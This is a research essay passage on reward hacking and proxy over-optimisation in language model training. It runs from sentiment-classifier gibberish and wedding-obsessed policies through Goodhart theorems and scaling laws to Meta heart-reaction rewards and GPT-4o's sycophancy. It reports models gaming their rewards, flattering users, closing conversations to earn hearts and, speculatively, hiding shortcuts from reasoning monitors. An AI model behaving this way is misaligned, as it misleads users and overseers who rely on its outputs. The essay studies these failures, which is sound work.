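The KL penalty had kept the trained policies readable. Ziegler and colleagues found that letting the policy move further from the original model raised rewards but made the text less natural. They also trained a policy on the Amazon classifier without the penalty. Given a test opening about whether a man had been on the aircraft that exploded, this policy wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" It continued openings about love and a dress in almost the same way. The average score was about 8, so the classifier rated this text 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for varied output produced slightly different gibberish, including the phrase "Love this ride".

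This failure comes before any question of norms. The classifier was trained on real reviews, so its scores were meaningless for strings that no reviewer would write. The failure is also easy to spot, so nobody would release a model that wrote like this.

OpenAI once accidentally over-trained a policy on a reward model for positive sentiment. The account is second-hand, from a researcher who heard it from Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2019 paper, and retold it on an online forum. Whatever opening the policy received, its continuation ended up at a wedding party. It usually got there by a plausible route, but at least once it ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding.

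One participant in the forum discussion suggested that the reward came from a weak predictor of sentiment, which was probably much more confident that weddings are positive than that other happy events are. A wedding would then be the highest-scoring continuation however the story began. Another participant pointed out that this kind of training scores each output in isolation, so a model gets no more reward for varying its outputs than for repeating weddings.

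Only the KL penalty counteracts this, and its effect can weaken quite suddenly as $\beta$ falls. Suppose the original model turns one story in a thousand into a wedding, and a wedding scores two points more than anything else it writes. Under the formula for the best policy, weddings make up less than 1% of the stories at $\beta = 1$, about 5% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 96% at $\beta = 0.2$.

The wedding story is an anecdote without published transcripts or training settings, and the openings came only from fiction. It is still believable, because most of the published stories at 10 nats already contained a smile, and a reward that favours smiles could well lead to weddings with further optimisation.

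Wedding parties break no norms, so a checker that scored each story separately for norm-following would probably have passed nearly all of them. The policy had stopped responding to the situation in the opening, which is a serious fault in story-writing, but it had not started to describe bad behaviour. In the toy case about Colin, heavy training for sentiment filled the stories with cheating because gleeful cheating scored highest. At OpenAI, weddings apparently scored highest. Whether over-training on sentiment damages norm-following therefore depends on which texts score highest, and a correlation measured on ordinary text gives little information about those.

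### Film reviews become a standard test

The sentiment classifier worked less well than human choices as a source of reward in 2019, but researchers kept using it to test training methods because it is convenient. Maas and colleagues published 50,000 IMDb film reviews in 2011, each labelled positive or negative, and ready-made classifiers can score new reviews, so nobody has to hire labellers. Software guides helped to spread the practice. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial for the trlX library, uses a sentiment classifier to show newcomers how to supply a reward function.

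Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made film-review sentiment one of their main tests. Their method, known as DPO, removes the separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy and rearranges it to give the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for any two continuations of one prompt, so it disappears when they are compared. Developers can then train the policy directly on pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred continuation and $y_l$ the other one:

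$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\rho(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\rho(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Lowering the loss increases how likely the preferred text is relative to the rejected text, compared with the original model.

For the sentiment test, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, the same size of model as in the 2019 experiment, on film reviews. They used it to generate four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, each two to eight tokens long, and used a sentiment classifier to pick the winner of every pair. They then trained policies with several methods and settings, 22 runs in all, and plotted the average sentiment score against the KL divergence from the starting model. DPO achieved the highest score at a given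 divergence. It outperformed even a version of PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm, that received the classifier's true scores, while DPO had only the pairwise results.

The paper explains that it used the sentiment test because comparing methods in this way requires a known reward, and here the classifier is the reward. No such function exists for summaries and dialogue, so GPT-4 judged which output was better. The reasoning is sound for a study of algorithms. Because the labels in the sentiment test can't be wrong, a policy that scores badly on it does so because of the algorithm.

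The labels in this test are correct by definition. Ziegler and colleagues called such labels mock sentiment, a somewhat artificial stand-in for human judgement, but the DPO paper treats them as the "ground truth". Because the classifier is both proxy and target, the covariance between the two is the classifier's variance, which is never negative, so a higher sentiment score can never count as a failure. The test would still detect a policy exploiting a reward model that has learned the classifier's choices imperfectly, but it can't detect a gap between the classifier and anything people value.

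Researchers still use the test. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) labels pairs with the same classifier as the DPO paper, because the IMDb collection has no human preference labels, and applies it to models of up to 7 billion parameters. *PITA* (2025), which presents a way to steer a model while it generates text, scores continuations of 5,000 test prompts with a different, smaller classifier, so even the ground truth varies between papers.

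*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) starts from a model trained with DPO and adjusts its hidden states at ten strengths. On 2,048 prompts, this raised the sentiment score above DPO's, but the highest scores came with greater divergence from the pre-DPO model. The paper notes that these results don't establish which version of its controller is better at equal divergence.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, describe the classifier more modestly, as a "well-defined proxy reward". They studied how to choose the most informative pairs to label. With only 175 labelled pairs, their selection gave GPT-2-large a better curve than an arbitrary selection did. For dialogue, they also lacked a clear reward and used GPT-4.1 as the judge.

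*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) studies groups of people with different preferences. Its simulated majority values only brevity, while its simulated minority uses a score made up of 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. This is a reasonable way to test whether an algorithm neglects a small group, since the experimenter knows exactly what each group wants. The result is not evidence about real minorities, whose wishes are unlikely to reduce to short, positive film reviews.

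### What a better curve measures

A better curve of reward against KL divergence shows that a method extracts more sentiment for each unit of change to the model. Norm-following can rise, fall or stay the same meanwhile. The toy case of theft, kindness and gleeful cheating makes this concrete. These two policies diverge from its original model by the same amount:

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Average sentiment score | Stories that follow the norm |
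|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible sentiment at this divergence | 0.51 | 1.26 | 62% |
| Always writes the act of kindness | 0.51 | 1.00 | 100% |

On a sentiment chart, the policy that always writes about kindness looks poorly trained. A developer who chose the algorithm with the best sentiment curve would end up with a policy that gets more than a third of the stories wrong.

Another limitation of the film-review test is that it rewards praise for every film, although the most relevant norm for a reviewer is honesty. A critic who praises every film misleads readers about the bad ones. The test does not reveal this conflict because the openings are at most eight tokens long and usually contain no fact about the film for the review to misrepresent. The conflict would appear if the prompt included the writer's real opinion and the model still had to be positive.

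The test can still be useful to people who care about norms. An algorithm that can't raise a simple, exactly known score would probably struggle with a subtle one, and a more efficient algorithm should help when the reward is a good one. But a more efficient algorithm would also amplify any mistakes in the reward. To find out about norms, researchers would have to score the same outputs for norm-following too, and plot both scores against the divergence. The point where the norm-following score started to fall while the sentiment score kept rising would show how far the model could be trained for sentiment before it followed the norm less well.

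## Why can training break a proxy that was correlated with the target?

Heavy training favours the texts that score highest, which can be so rare that a check on ordinary samples misses them. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example in which a model can produce only three outputs and its reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone.

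| | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| True quality | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Irrelevant feature | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Proxy score | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Output C is a poor answer with so much of the irrelevant feature that the proxy scores it slightly above A. The correlation between proxy and quality among the original model's outputs is still 0.88, because A and B make up 98% of them and the proxy ranks those two correctly. A developer who read 50 samples would have a 36% chance of seeing no C, in which case the proxy would look perfect.

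Training with a KL penalty multiplies each original probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ and rescales the products to sum to one. At $\beta = 0.1$ the multipliers are about 493, 122 and 602. The products are 241.4, 59.5 and 12.0, which sum to 313, so the new probability of A is 241.4/313, or 77%. The same steps with smaller values of $\beta$ give the other rows.

| Policy | A | B | C | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
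|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0 | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.02 | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 0.70 | 0.622 | 0.85 |
| β = 0.005 | 31.0% | under 0.1% | 69.0% | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| β close to 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.40 |

The proxy score rises in every row. Quality also rises while there is plenty of B for A to replace. Once B has almost gone, the policy can raise its score only by replacing A with C, and each replacement raises the score by 0.02 and lowers quality by 0.5. Quality peaks at 0.86 when $\beta$ is about 0.035, by which point the proxy score has made about three quarters of its possible gain. When $\beta$ is below about 0.008, the policy is worse than the original model, so it meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking.

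The 0.88 correlation mostly reflects how the proxy ranks A and B, but the end result of training depends on how it ranks A and C. OpenAI's wedding-party policy was probably near the bottom row of a similar table, with weddings as C.

Wang and colleagues describe a reward as a compressed version of a complicated aim, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score. Under the formula above, such a tie alone does no harm, because two outputs with equal scores keep the relative probability they had before training. But real training only approximates the formula, and Wang and colleagues expect it to drift towards whichever output is easier to produce.

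### Is any proxy safe under unlimited training?

Skalse and colleagues asked when raising a proxy could never lower the true reward, whatever route training takes. Their answer relies on the average score being linear in the policy's probabilities. With three outputs, each policy is a point in a triangle, and the policies with a given average proxy score form a straight line across it. The policies with a given average true reward form another line. If the two lines cross, some change to the policy will raise the proxy and lower the true reward. This conflict disappears only if the lines are parallel and both scores increase in the same direction, in which case the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

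The general theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions. It assumes that neither reward is constant, and that the set of allowed policies has room for small changes in every direction. Under these conditions, an unhackable proxy must rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. The same holds if we consider only policies that already score close to the maximum on the proxy, because small changes in every direction are still possible there.

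For example, suppose a cleaning robot's owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but rewards it only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom. If the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, this proxy is unhackable, because no list that scores higher on the proxy cleans fewer rooms. This changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while cleaning only the attic on a random half of days earns an average of 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

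Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any finite list of policies, there is a non-constant proxy that differs from the true reward but never reverses its ranking of any two policies. This result applies to a developer choosing between ten finished models. Reinforcement learning adjusts probabilities continuously, so the stricter theorem applies to it.

The theorem guarantees that a harmful step exists, but not that training will take it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a reason to expect that it often will. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, and a proxy leaves out at least one of them. More of any attribute is always better, but all of them draw on a limited resource. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could reduce that attribute a little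 further and use the freed resource for something the proxy rewards.

They illustrate this with a recommender system. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being equally, but users' limited attention caps the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. Suppose the system starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement quality and 6.4 units each of variety and well-being, for a total value of 18.8, and that no amount can fall below zero. An algorithm rewarded only for revenue and engagement quality can first raise the total to 20, which it reaches when all four amounts are equal. It then keeps increasing revenue and engagement quality until variety and well-being are both zero and the total has fallen to 14.1.

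A second theorem gives conditions under which optimising the proxy eventually pushes total value below any given level. The conditions are that, for any level of value, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set, and that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Skalse and colleagues point out that such results require each further unit of a rewarded attribute to add less value and take more away from the other attributes.

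In short texts, cheerfulness and consideration plausibly compete for space. Ziegler and colleagues' policy had 24 tokens for each continuation, and if it uses them all to describe a constable's twinkling eyes, it has none left for him to ask how he can help. A longer text can fit both. Where the two don't compete, leaving consideration out of the reward need not reduce it.

### Errors that a KL penalty does not stop

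Limited resources are only one source of trouble. A reward can also contain plain errors, and developers often rely on the KL penalty to keep these in check. Whether it can depends partly on how extreme the errors get. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as

$$U = V + X$$

where $V$ is the true value of an output and $X$ is the error. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

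Whether training breaks the proxy depends largely on whether its error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Extreme errors are then rare, but so large that a policy can raise its average score by producing only a few of them. Suppose the original model's outputs score above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, so that one in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that raises the share of such outputs to 1% gains about 15 points on average and diverges from the original by only 0.15 nats. If 1 in 100,000 of its outputs instead score above a million, the average gain is the same, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, no policy that close to the original could gain more than about 0.02 points.

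The penalty thus falls towards zero while the proxy score can rise without limit, so no value of $\beta$ rules such policies out. If true value is light-tailed, its average barely changes, because nearly all the outputs are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues' theorem holds however error and value are related. It shows that these policies exist, but training may not find them, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together.

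Light-tailed errors are harmless if they are also independent of true value. The training factor then splits into two parts:

$$e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\, e^{X/\beta}$$

The second part does not affect $V$, so average true value is the same as if $V$ alone had been the reward at the same $\beta$. The error makes the policy diverge further without reducing average true value. If true value has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

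Kwa and colleagues then examined the scores of two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most samples of scores looked roughly bell-shaped, although one set for random text was ambiguous. They also searched directly for strings with unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. Current reward models therefore seem to be light-tailed, though nobody can search every possible string.

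The assumption that a proxy's errors are independent of quality is much less realistic. In Gans's example the scores are bounded, so heavy tails can't cause the failure. The proxy's errors for A, B and C are −0.28, −0.12 and +0.24, so it overrates the worst output, C. Errors that average out to zero at every level of quality can also cause failure. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the proxy misscores only middling outputs, rating them too low as often as too high. Selecting for very high scores then picks out the middling outputs it overrates, and excellent outputs lose their advantage.

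The same objection applies to a sentiment reward. If the target is norm-following, a text about a character who cheats gleefully scores too high because the cheating makes the character happy, so the error depends on the norm violation. Developers can limit the tails by rewarding the classifier's probability, which can't exceed 1, instead of the log odds that Ziegler and colleagues used. But this doesn't change how the texts rank, so those about gleeful cheating still score highest.

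### What a correlation guarantees

The results so far might suggest that a correlation is worthless once training begins. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that it does guarantee something, provided that the policy stays close enough to the original model. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the original model's outputs, $\Delta$ the change in an average brought about by training, and $\sigma$ a standard deviation among the original outputs. Then

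$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved. It equals the ratio of the policy's probability for an output to the original model's, averaged over the policy's own outputs, minus one. The theorem assumes that $r$ is positive and that the policy produces only outputs the original model could have produced. Under these assumptions, it holds for any policy and any true reward with the stated correlation.

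Applied to Gans's three outputs, the guarantee turns out to be fairly tight.

| Policy | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed change in quality (at least) | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 0.36 | +0.06 | +0.08 |
| β = 0.02 | 1.15 | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| β = 0.005 | 23.0 | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| β close to 0 | 49.0 | −0.37 | −0.34 |

A developer who knew only the correlation, the proxy scores and the probabilities could have used the formula to confirm that quality had risen with $\beta$ as low as 0.02. At $\beta = 0.005$, the formula would no longer have ruled out a fall in quality.

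The guarantee weakens quickly as the correlation drops. For any policy, the proxy's gain in standard deviations is at most the square root of $\chi^2$. The formula guarantees an improvement only if the gain is more than $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times that limit. With a correlation of 0.88, the gain must exceed 48% of the limit, which allows plenty of training. With the 0.26 that Al Nahian and colleagues found between sentiment and norms in a comic strip, it must exceed 97%, which only quite light training is likely to achieve. The 0.26 also comes from another kind of text, whereas the theorem requires the correlation among the model's own outputs.

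Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence, because it rises much faster when a policy starts producing texts that the original model rarely wrote. At $\beta = 0.005$, output C becomes about 35 times as common as it was. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, which is about 3.5 for C, while the chi-squared divergence is based on the average of the ratio itself. In their language-model experiment, the best chi-squared penalty gave a true reward of 16.94, against 16.81 for the best KL penalty. This difference is small compared with the variation between KL runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.27, against 0.07 for the chi-squared runs.

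### The curve of over-optimisation

None of these theorems predicts how soon a particular reward will fail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of outputs, then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

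Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold score is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy reward model and the amount of data behind it. The gain rises at first, peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and is back to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$. The second distance is $e$ times the first, and KL divergence is the square of distance. A policy that goes on to about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak has therefore lost everything it had gained, even though its proxy score may still be climbing.

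Larger policies gained less from the training but over-optimised about as much as small ones. At a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score. In these experiments, the penalty seems to have added little beyond what stopping early would have achieved. This is compatible with the benefit that Laidlaw and colleagues found, since a well-chosen penalty can stop a policy near its peak gold score.

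The curve also appears in methods that don't use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the most that optimisation can add to the gold score is roughly

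$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of gold scores and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof assumes that gold scores are bell-shaped and independent of each other, and that nobody picks the pairs for comparison with knowledge of the scores.

The two parts of the formula describe two limits on the policy. With a small KL budget, it can't move far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. A larger budget allows it to move further, but eventually the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify which of the remaining responses are better. The sensible budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every response were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the attainable gain by only about 40%.

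To test the dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the square root of $M$ explained only 80.3%. The slow growth is therefore more certain than the exact shape of the curve.

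Like the film-review tests, these experiments are limited because a model supplies the ground truth. The proxies are wrong because they were trained on too few of the gold model's labels, and more labels bring them closer to the gold model. In the theory behind the 2026 law, the proxy used to show that the gain is attainable is the expected gold score given the comparisons, so it is right on average. A sentiment reward for norm-following has a different fault, because collecting more mood labels or counting more heart emojis would measure mood or emojis more accurately without bringing the reward closer to the norm.

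### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

A legal experiment avoids this limitation, because its questions have known answers. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions about matters such as hearsay and jurisdiction. The reward combined the number of citations (weighted 1.0), the number of legal terms (0.7) and the length of the response (0.3), and did not depend on whether the answer was correct. They applied a KL penalty throughout training.

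The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 during training, while the true reward, which was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, stayed near zero. The counts of answers show that training was nevertheless harmful.

| On 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Answered correctly | 50.0% | 7.2% |
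| Answered wrongly | 40.0% | 3.7% |
| Average true reward | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The trained model had almost stopped answering. It gave far fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones, and because a missing answer counted as zero, the average true reward hardly changed. A developer who monitored only that average would have missed the collapse, so the choice of measure matters for the target as well as for the proxy.

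The model may have stopped giving answers simply because its responses were cut off. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, and the software truncated every response at 256 tokens. The reward for length kept rising beyond that limit, so the responses grew until there was no room for the last line. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet say whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer, and running it with a higher limit would help settle this. When the model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, up from 56%, but this is based on about 35 answers. The study used one model and one training run.

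It is also doubtful that the reward was ever a proxy in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, because its correlation with the true reward stayed near zero during training. On a smaller set of 84 questions, correct answers scored slightly lower, even before training, on a related measure that mostly reflected length. The experiment therefore rewarded an attribute that people merely associate with good legal work. A check on ordinary outputs would have caught this mistake.

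Sahoo and Shenk suggest asking for the answer first, capping the reward for length and adding a reward for correctness. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 on the proxy, while the average response in the second half of training scored about 1.0. A correct one-line answer would therefore need a correctness reward of more than 2 points to score as well as a long, evasive one.

### The attribute or the grader's approval

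In all these cases, training makes the model produce more of some attribute, such as happy words or citations. A capable model could instead learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. The two are hard to tell apart while the grader stays the same. If the grader changed, a model that had learned to write cheerfully would carry on doing so, while one that had learned the general strategy would switch to whatever the new grader rewarded.

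Wang and colleagues conclude from recent experiments that the second kind of learning can happen. They argue that training on seemingly harmless shortcuts can teach a model to treat its evaluator as something separate from the task, and that the model can carry this strategy over to other tasks. One could test this by teaching a model that its grader rewards one thing and its users want another, then observing which one the model favours. Repeating the test at several stages of training would show whether the tendency grows. The behaviour of a model with this tendency would depend on its beliefs about the grader as well as on the attributes that its reward measures.

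Such a model could also be hard to detect. If developers penalised every shortcut it mentioned in its written reasoning, it might keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

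## What happens when the user's pleasure is the reward?

Developers can score the user's response to a model's text instead of the text itself. Users write back happily, tap a heart or carry on talking, and a company can record millions of these reactions at almost no cost. The reactions also come from the person the model is supposed to serve, whereas a hired labeller has no stake in the conversation. But they measure pleasure, which can conflict with a norm. If Colin told a chatbot that he had won his prize by copying, he would probably enjoy hearing that everybody copies now and then.

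### Happy replies

The best early evidence for a sentiment reward comes from an MIT experiment reported in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's response. They then trained new bots on these records, each with a single reward. For the sentiment reward, they ran the user's messages through a model that predicts which emojis suit a text, and turned the predictions into a score that rises with happy emojis and falls with unhappy ones. A KL penalty kept every bot close to the original model.

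Ninety crowd workers talked to the bots and gave 718 ratings on seven-point scales for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. Each total below is the sum of the five average scores, so the maximum is 35.

| Reward | Total rating | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of the user's messages | 15.40 | ±1.49 |
| Questions asked by the bot | 14.71 | ±1.63 |
| Number of words the user typed | 13.70 | ±1.44 |
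| Improvement in the user's sentiment | 13.60 | ±1.63 |
| Length of the conversation | 13.57 | ±1.84 |
| Users' up- and downvotes | 13.00 | ±1.65 |
| Users' laughter (counting "ha") | 12.98 | ±1.60 |
| Similarity between the bot's and the user's messages | 12.43 | ±1.75 |

Sentiment scored highest, 2.40 points ahead of explicit votes, but the two margins overlap. The paper does not define the margins. If they are 95% confidence intervals, the gap only just exceeds its own margin of about 2.2 points, which is weak evidence for a winner picked from eight. Users also seldom voted, so the bot had little to learn from votes. Sentiment's lead over the reward for questions is well within the margins, even though that reward ignored the user's reaction and rewarded the bot only for question words and question marks.

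Jaques and colleagues note that their trained bots drew more positive reactions than the original model but did not get better quality ratings. They think the rewards leave out part of what makes a conversation good.

All the bots trained on users' reactions became more cheerful and supportive. One of them answered "hey, what's up?" by telling the user how happy it was that they were not alone. The bot rewarded for laughter became especially cheerful and supportive, though it did not clearly make people laugh more. Cheerful messages tend to draw cheerful replies, so rewarding a bot for the user's tone can train the bot's own tone. No one scored these conversations for whether the bots followed norms.

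### Heart emojis at Meta

Meta tried a similar idea with the users of its chatbot. Users can press and hold any of the chatbot's messages to add a heart, and about 0.1% of messages receive one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict the probability of a heart. They used a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough of them to learn from. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model scored the message with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

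The team chose heart reactions partly because they correlated with user retention. A rate of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher on a new user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up reactions. People who already like a chatbot probably both give hearts and return, so the correlation does not show that giving hearts causes users to stay.

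Before training a chatbot on the reward model, Han and colleagues compared its predictions with ten earlier live tests. In each test, the company had given a new version of the chatbot to a random group of users and recorded how the heart rate changed. The reward model scored each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart rate.

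The result is good evidence that the reward model can predict which of several ordinary versions will get more hearts. Ten versions are a small sample, but even allowing for chance, the correlation is probably above 0.8. However, the comparison is only between predicted and actual hearts, so the 0.95 correlation does not show whether replies that earn hearts are helpful, honest or considerate. The team also had not trained any of the ten versions to maximise predicted hearts, and the correlation may not hold after such training.

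The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three used a KL penalty and rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). They differed only in the weight on predicted hearts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
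| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heart rate rose much as the reward model had predicted. The model's average score increased by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, and both figures fall within the margins of the live results (about 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%, respectively). These margins are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user can send many. With wider margins, the aggressive version's gain would still be distinguishable from zero, but the moderate version's might not be.

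The reward model continued to predict hearts, and real people tapped more of them, so the proxy did not fail as OpenAI's Amazon-review classifier did when it gave its highest scores to gibberish. The problem was that hearts did not reliably indicate good replies.

Han and colleagues report the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. The aggressive version lost 0.25 points. On the usual scale for such models, annotators would prefer a typical baseline reply to a typical reply from the aggressive version about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but limited loss.

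Both trained versions also ended replies with roughly half as many follow-up questions and tended to close the conversation. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

The goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. If that ratio held, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total number of hearts. Most of the 28% rise must come from something else, such as farewells that don't use "bye" or the more cheerful tone that the team found with a sentiment classifier. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

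This study comes closest to addressing a norm in its findings on refusals. The reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a chatbot's refusal. Filtering such examples out of the training data helped only slightly, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the penalty. In general, they found that hearts correlated positively with helpfulness but negatively with safety, which made hearts a poor proxy for safe behaviour even before training.

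The reward model was also bad at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

### Why goodbyes attract hearts

A user who taps a heart has both approved of the message and bothered to react. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates these two steps. Applied to hearts, the separation gives

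$$P(\text{heart}) = P(\text{approves}) \times P(\text{reacts}\mid\text{approves})$$

Suppose 80% of users approve of a useful clarifying question, but only 1 in 1,000 of them reacts with a heart. The question then gets a heart 0.08% of the time. If 60% approve of a friendly farewell and 4 in 1,000 of them react with a heart, the farewell gets one 0.24% of the time. A perfect predictor of hearts would score the farewell three times as high, even though fewer users approve of it.

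Another team at Meta found this pattern in thumbs-up reactions. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe in *CharacterFlywheel* 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave no reaction to an early clarifying question and saved their thumbs-up for the final answer, so models trained to predict thumbs-ups favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. These predictors sometimes relied on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier instead of the quality of the latest response.

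The team judged such predictors unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They used two of them, which predicted thumbs-ups and whether the user would continue the conversation, only as extra scores when choosing training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two responses.

Even with this main reward, Nie and colleagues over-optimised once. A reward model trained on user traffic scored the twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, and the share of users engaging hardly changed. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, had scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time, so there was a warning before release. The team now aims to keep these win rates below 65%. The proxy failed to track even the company's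 commercial aim, engagement, which is itself far from a social norm.

Written reactions carry more information than an emoji, since a user may explain what was wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) extracted such feedback from two large collections of chat logs. Training on what the feedback said, as well as on whether it was positive or negative, improved answers to short test questions but not to longer and more complex ones.

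### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or sound judgement. OpenAI's ChatGPT update of 24 and 25 April 2025 made the GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

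The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations may have worsened the sycophancy in some cases.

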